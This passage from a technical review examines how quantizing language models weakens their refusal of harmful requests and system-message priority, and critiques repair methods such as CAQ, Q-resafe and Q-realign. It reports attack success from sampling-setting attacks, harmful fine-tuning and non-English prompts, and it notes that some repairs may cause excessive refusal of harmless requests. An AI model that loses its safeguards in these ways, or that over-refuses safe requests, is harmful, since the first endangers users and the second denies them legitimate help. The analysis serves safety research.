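A model that ignores roles scores 0, and one that always obeys the system message scores 1. Suppose the original model lists the verbs in 60% of its responses when that instruction is in the system message and in 20% when it is in the user message, a difference of 40 points. If a quantized copy has shares of 50% and 10%, it lists the verbs less often, but the difference is still 40 points, so the role matters as much as before. If the shares are 50% and 30%, the difference has halved, and the hierarchy has weakened. A test that put the instruction only in the system message would show the same 10-point drop in both cases.

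Swapping the roles also swaps the order of the instructions, because the system message comes first. To measure the effect of order alone, the researcher would also put both instructions into one user message, in each order. Reference and aligned prompts like IHEval's would show whether a build can still do the tasks.

Those checks are essential at very low bit widths. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) finds that 2-bit models break down on inputs in general, while 4-bit models become unstable mainly on difficult ones. Models may also fail in different ways. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool-use tasks. At 3 bits, one failed mostly by fixating on a tool, while another did not. A program that checks only for the correct answer would count such a failure as disobedience.

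All builds should run in the same software and receive the same tokens, including any default system message. An 8-bit build would serve as a control, as in Kaya's experiment. At 8 bits, Kaya saw at most 10% of choices change. At that rate, a comparison on 1,000 conflicts would have a standard error of at most √(0.10/1000), or about 1 percentage point, which is precise enough to detect a 3-point change in the share of replies that follow the system message.

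The original model must also follow the hierarchy reasonably well, or there will be little adherence for quantization to reduce. To test the attention cache, the researcher could round only the system message's entries, then only the user's, then both. Computing V-Steer's totals A and B in every build would show whether influence shifts from the system instruction to the user's when behaviour changes.

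## Can quantization be made to preserve safety behaviour?

Several methods add a safety goal to quantization, and the resulting models give fewer harmful replies than ordinary quantized models. But the largest gains come from training the quantized model or steering its activations, which can add safety that the original model lacked. The methods that only protect existing weights usually leave 60% of them in 16 bits. None of the four main papers appears to report how often its quantized models refuse harmless requests.

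An ordinary quantizer doesn't aim at refusal. GPTQ and similar methods try to minimize

‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

where W is a weight matrix, X holds its inputs on a sample of text, and Q is the rounding. (If only the weights are rounded, Q(X) is just X.) The sample is usually general text, such as passages from Wikipedia, with few requests that a model should refuse. The formula also penalizes an output error along the refusal direction no more than an equally large error in any other direction. Refusal should survive if the total error is small enough, but nothing in the formula protects it when the error is large.

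### Choosing which rounding errors to make

One approach keeps the weights fixed and looks for rounding errors that do less harm to safety. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this for models with 4-bit weights and activations. Their method is contrastive alignment quantization (CAQ), which they first called alignment-aware quantization.

CAQ builds on OSTQuant, which learns rescalings as well as rotations like SpinQuant's. These transformations can affect the model only through its rounding errors. Kaya's experiment suggests that changing those errors could affect refusal, since errors of the same size but different patterns moved refusal in different directions.

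CAQ compares the quantized copy with both the chat model and the base model from which developers trained it:

1. The chat model and the base model each predict the next token on 128 samples of Wikipedia text.
2. CAQ selects the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two models.
3. It adjusts the transformations to reduce the loss L = KL(chat ‖ copy) − 0.75 · KL(base ‖ copy).
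4. GPTQ then rounds the transformed weights.

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term pulls the copy towards the chat model on the first set of tokens, and the second pushes it away from the base model on the second set.

The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of about 11,400 multiple-choice questions about safety.

| Model | Chat model, 16-bit | GPTQ | OSTQuant | CAQ |
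|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 36.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0% | 35.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4% | 36.9% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

Most of the recovery comes from OSTQuant, which has no safety goal. Plain GPTQ badly degraded these models at 4-bit activations. Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 61 with GPTQ, compared with 8.3 with OSTQuant. The safety loss then added 2.6 points in that model and less than a point in the other two. Qwen2-7B's gain of 0.3 points could be due to chance. Of the five values tried on Llama-3.1-8B for the 0.75 in the formula, 0.75 also gave the best SafetyBench score, while the other four scored 58.1% to 59.0%.

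SafetyBench is also a poor measure of refusal. On its questions about offensive content, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4%, while the safety-trained chat model scored only 56.8%. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, GPTQ cut the same chat model's SafetyBench accuracy from 76.5% to 34.7%, but attack success on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that models should refuse, rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Wee and colleagues do report that CAQ had the lowest attack success on AdvBench among the methods they compared, but only for Qwen2-7B.

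The loss can also reward a copy for refusing more than the original. Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with "Sure". The chat model gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives 0.2 and 0.8. Leaving out constants, the loss is

−(0.9 − 0.75 × 0.2) · ln p(refusal) − (0.1 − 0.75 × 0.8) · ln p(Sure) = −0.75 · ln p(refusal) + 0.5 · ln p(Sure)

A copy that matches the chat model exactly has a loss of −1.07. One that refuses with probability 0.99 has a better loss, −2.30, and the loss keeps falling as p(Sure) approaches zero. Wee and colleagues state that a version of the loss without the 500-token limit is lowest when the copy matches the chat model, but the same example contradicts that too. In their tests of that version, perplexity reached 69,031 when they raised the 0.75 to 1. With the token limit it stayed at 8.4, so the limit keeps the method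 stable in practice.

The loss may not be specific to safety. Fine-tuning changes a base model's tone, format and willingness to follow instructions as well as its refusals. On Wikipedia text, the base and fine-tuned models probably differ most on tokens that have little to do with refusal.

### Keeping some weights in 16 bits

Another approach is to find the weights that matter most for safety and leave them unrounded. If this worked with a small set of weights, it would also help locate refusal in the model.

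Critical Weight Protection gives each weight the score

I_safe − β · I_gen

where I is the average squared gradient, an estimate of how strongly a small change in the weight affects the model's loss. I_safe uses 128 examples from AdvBench and I_gen uses 128 ordinary instructions. A weight therefore scores highly if it affects replies to harmful requests more than it affects other replies. The method adds a similar score for social bias, keeps the top 60% of weights in 16 bits, and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

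*Q-resafe* includes a similar variant for AWQ that instead scores each weight by |w · ∂L/∂w|, the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. This score, called SNIP, estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were deleted. The variant also selects 60% of the weights by default.

Such copies are hardly 4-bit models, because keeping a share k of the weights in 16 bits and the rest in 4 raises the average to 16k + 4(1 − k) bits per weight. The average is 11.2 bits for k = 60%, 8.8 for 40% and 6.4 for 20%, not counting the space needed to record which weights are protected. An ordinary 8-bit copy is smaller than the first two, and in most audits it refuses about as well as the original.

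The *Q-resafe* variant seemed to prevent a loss of refusal. The researchers attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by varying the sampling settings, such as the temperature. Averaged over the paper's six settings, attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time against the original model, 36.4% against the 4-bit AWQ version and 25.0% against the *Q-resafe* version.

Protecting random weights should also help, though. In the approximation used for Kaya's results, the change in a model's refusal score is the sum of small contributions from all the weights. Protecting a random 60% of them would remove 60% of that sum on average. If attack success changes in proportion to the score, it would be about 29%. The observed 25.0% is lower, which is weak evidence that the selected weights matter more than average.

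However, rounding may not have caused the loss. AWQ raised attack success to 34.6% at 8 bits, nearly as much as at 4 bits, even though 8-bit rounding steps are about 17 times smaller. A difference in how the researchers ran the original and the AWQ copies could explain this better than rounding. Such a difference would also make the protected copy's recovery hard to interpret.

Neither paper appears to compare the selected weights with the same number of randomly chosen ones. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* comes closer with two other comparisons.

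The first comparison, in Llama-3.1-8B, is between protecting weights chosen by the paper's own score and protecting the same number chosen by SNIP. With 20% of the weights protected, SNIP gave lower attack success on Do-Not-Answer (3.4% against 4.8%) but higher attack success on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests (9.3% against 6.7%). Plain AWQ already matched the original model on both tests, so there was no lost refusal behaviour to restore.

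The second comparison reverses the score to protect weights important for general ability over those important for fairness. The reversed copy did worse on fairness than plain AWQ, which is odd because leaving 60% of the weights unrounded should normally bring a copy closer to the original. The researchers didn't run this test for safety, where it would help most. Weights that matter for everything, such as the super weights described earlier, also matter for refusal, so protecting them would restore refusal without showing that it is stored in them.

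These studies also don't establish whether the protected weights are small or large. The SNIP score multiplies each weight by its gradient, so it favours large weights and is very low for weights near zero. The squared gradient doesn't include the weight's size. A method that protects 60% of all weights must protect at least a fifth of the smaller half and at least a fifth of the larger half.

A sharper test would protect only 1% of the weights, which adds about 0.12 bits per weight. It would compare four ways of choosing them: by safety score, by general importance, at random, and at random but matched in magnitude to the safety-scored weights. If refusal returned only when the weights chosen by safety score were protected, that would be good evidence that refusal depends on a small, specific group of weights. Comparison with the magnitude-matched set would also show whether the weights'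 magnitude explains the result.

### Refusal in Korean and Arabic

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* also tests whether quantized models stay safe in languages other than English. It uses MultiJail, which has the same 315 harmful prompts in each language, and samples three replies to each prompt. A judge model labels each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or unnatural). The table shows the percentage of safe replies. In the last column, 60% of the weights stay in 16 bits.

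| Model | Language | 16-bit | GPTQ | AWQ | AWQ, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| | Korean | 50.9 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| | Arabic | 57.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| | Korean | 15.2 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| | Arabic | 31.9 | 15.3 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 87.1 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
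| | Korean | 81.3 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| | Arabic | 81.4 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

Four-bit rounding reduced safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case, because the unquantized model was almost as safe in those languages as in English. GPTQ left its English score unchanged but lowered its Korean score by 7 points and its Arabic score by 9. An audit that used only English prompts would have missed these drops. Narrower decision margins in Korean and Arabic could explain them, since most safety training is probably in English.

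The protected copies did better than plain AWQ in eight of the nine rows, but the gains are suspiciously large. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 15.2% of the Korean prompts before quantization, while its protected copy did so for 66.1%. Protecting weights can at best preserve the safety the original model had. Rounding errors in the other 40% of weights could by chance make a model more cautious, but a gain of 51 points seems far too large for that. A difference in prompts or settings between the two runs is a more plausible explanation. Fewer invalid replies could also account for part of the gain, because invalid replies don't count as safe.

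### Training the quantized copy

The main version of Q-resafe trains the copy after rounding:

1. The original model and the quantized copy each answer the same prompts.
2. Each pair of replies becomes a training example, with the original's reply as the preferred one.
3. The method scores the copy's weights with SNIP and selects the top 60%. It repeats this selection every 1,000 steps.
4. It trains a low-rank addition to each weight matrix, limited to the selected weights, then rounds the addition to the copy's own format.

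The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l))])

Here y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the other reply, π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the copy from before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other.

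*Q-resafe* tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B. The next table shows how results for a 4-bit copy of Llama depended on the share of weights that training could change. The prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. MT-Bench rates conversation quality from 1 to 10.

| Weights updated | Attack success | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
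| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| All | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The jump to 42.2% comes from the copy with no training at all, so it doesn't prove that identifying safety-critical weights is essential, as the paper claims. Updating every weight, which requires no selection, gave the lowest attack success, so selection mainly saves computing time. In a separate comparison, ordinary DPO did as well as Q-resafe, with attack success of 2.4% for both on one kind of copy and 1.5% against 1.6% on another. Updating 20% of the weights achieved 70% of the full reduction, which looks more like evidence that safety is concentrated. But without a random 20% for comparison, this result may only show that training a fifth of a network is usually enough to change its behaviour.

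This method does more than preserve the original model. The fully updated copy scored 7.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.65 for the original Llama. Refusal also improved even though the prompts contained no harmful requests, which suggests that the training pulled the copy back towards the original's general style of reply. That may be good for users, but it isn't evidence about which weights rounding had damaged.

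### Quantization-aware training

Quantization-aware training lets a model adapt to rounding by simulating it during training. This can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless. *Q-resafe* tested LLM-QAT, which trains all the weights this way. It also tested QLoRA, which trains low-rank additions to a 4-bit model and which the paper puts in the same category. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, again with UltraChat as the training data. The original model's rate was 0.3%.

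| Bits per weight | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | AWQ | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.1% | 41.7% | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 42.3% | 17.4% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 67.3% | 29.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 82.0% | 38.6% | 12.4% |

For LLM-QAT and QLoRA, the rates at 8 and 4 bits are almost the same. Rounding should do far less damage at 8 bits than at 4, so the extra training is more likely to have caused most of the loss. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even without quantization. Below 4 bits, rounding clearly adds to the damage.

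Attack success was much higher with harmful training data. Fine-tuning the full-precision model on ten harmful examples raised it to 50.0%. With the same examples, the 4-bit versions reached 71.2% with LLM-QAT and 85.3% with QLoRA.

*Q-resafe* concludes that quantization-aware training generally preserves more safety than rounding a finished model, provided the training data are harmless, but its figures don't support this well. Of the two training methods, LLM-QAT preserved safety about as well as AWQ, a rounding method, at 4 bits and less well at 8, while QLoRA did worse than AWQ at every bit width. The test's system prompt also told the models always to carry out users' instructions, so the rates of harmful responses may be higher than in ordinary use. An obvious remedy is to include refusals in the training data, but *Q-resafe* leaves safety-aware versions of this training to future work.

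### Pushing activations towards refusal

Quantization can also repair safety that a model lost earlier. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) used the quantization step to restore refusals in chat models that had become unsafe after fine-tuning on data containing harmful examples.

They first trained a linear probe at each layer of the original, safe model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Next, they quantized the fine-tuned model with a method that learns how to rescale channels and where to clip large weights. The objective depended on the prompt:

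- For a harmless prompt, it was the usual reconstruction error.
- For a harmful prompt, it was log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), where h is the quantized activation and w and b are the probe's weights and offset.

The second loss falls from 2.13 to 0.13 as the probe's score, w·h + b, rises from −2 to 2, so minimizing it pushes harmful prompts further onto the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

The table shows the results when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The quantized models had 8-bit weights and activations.

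| Model | Harmful replies, fine-tuned → repaired | MMLU accuracy, fine-tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% → 8.7% | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% → 4.0% | 68.8% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% → 5.8% | 74.3% → 72.8% |

With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the repaired Llama gave harmful replies to 13.6% of requests. With both at 4 bits, the rate fell to 2.9%, but MMLU accuracy dropped to 28.4%, near the 25% expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues rightly call the lower rate meaningless, because the model could no longer write coherent text. The same thing happened when they used only harmful prompts for calibration.

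This experiment provides evidence about directions rather than individual weights. Moving the activations of harmful prompts along a direction learned from the safe model restored refusal, consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that adding the refusal direction induces refusal. A control that moved activations along random directions would strengthen this evidence. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary 8-bit rounding damages the direction, because fine-tuning had already damaged it.

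Chhabra and Khalili's repair method, AIRD, also strengthens the refusal direction, but they tested it on pruned models rather than quantized ones. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes projecting the low-rank additions of quantized models back into directions associated with safety.

### Do the repaired copies refuse too much?

A method that makes a model refuse everything would do well on most of these safety tests. The table shows the prompts used to build and test each method.

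| Method | Prompts used to build it | Safety tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAQ | Wikipedia text | SafetyBench, and AdvBench for one model | Perplexity and general knowledge and reasoning tests |
| Critical Weight Protection | AdvBench and ordinary English text | SafetyBench, Do-Not-Answer, HEx-PHI and MultiJail | AlpacaEval |
| Q-resafe | UltraChat, or harmful examples based on AdvBench | AdvBench | MT-Bench and AlpacaEval |
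| Q-realign | 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts | Part of AdvBench | MMLU, arithmetic and sentiment |

All four methods were tested on some safety prompts from a different source than those used to build them, so the results aren't just memorized refusals. Critical Weight Protection was tested most broadly, on several sets of prompts and two languages that its calibration data didn't include.

None of the tests in the table is designed to detect an increase in refusals of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The XSTest results of Abbas and colleagues showed that a quantized model can refuse many more of these prompts while its refusal of harmful ones hardly changes. The tests of ordinary ability would reveal a model that refused nearly everything. AlpacaEval, for example, compares replies to 805 everyday requests with those of a reference model. The protected Llama-3.1-8B won 74.4% of these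 comparisons, against 66.8% for the original, but everyday requests rarely sound dangerous.

The risk of refusing safe requests is probably greatest for CAQ and Q-realign. CAQ's loss can reward a quantized copy for refusing more than the original, and Q-realign moves harmful prompts without any examples of harmless prompts that sound alarming. Q-resafe's training pairs could correct both excessive and insufficient refusal if they included such prompts. If the copy refused a safe question that the original had answered, training would teach it to prefer the original's answer.
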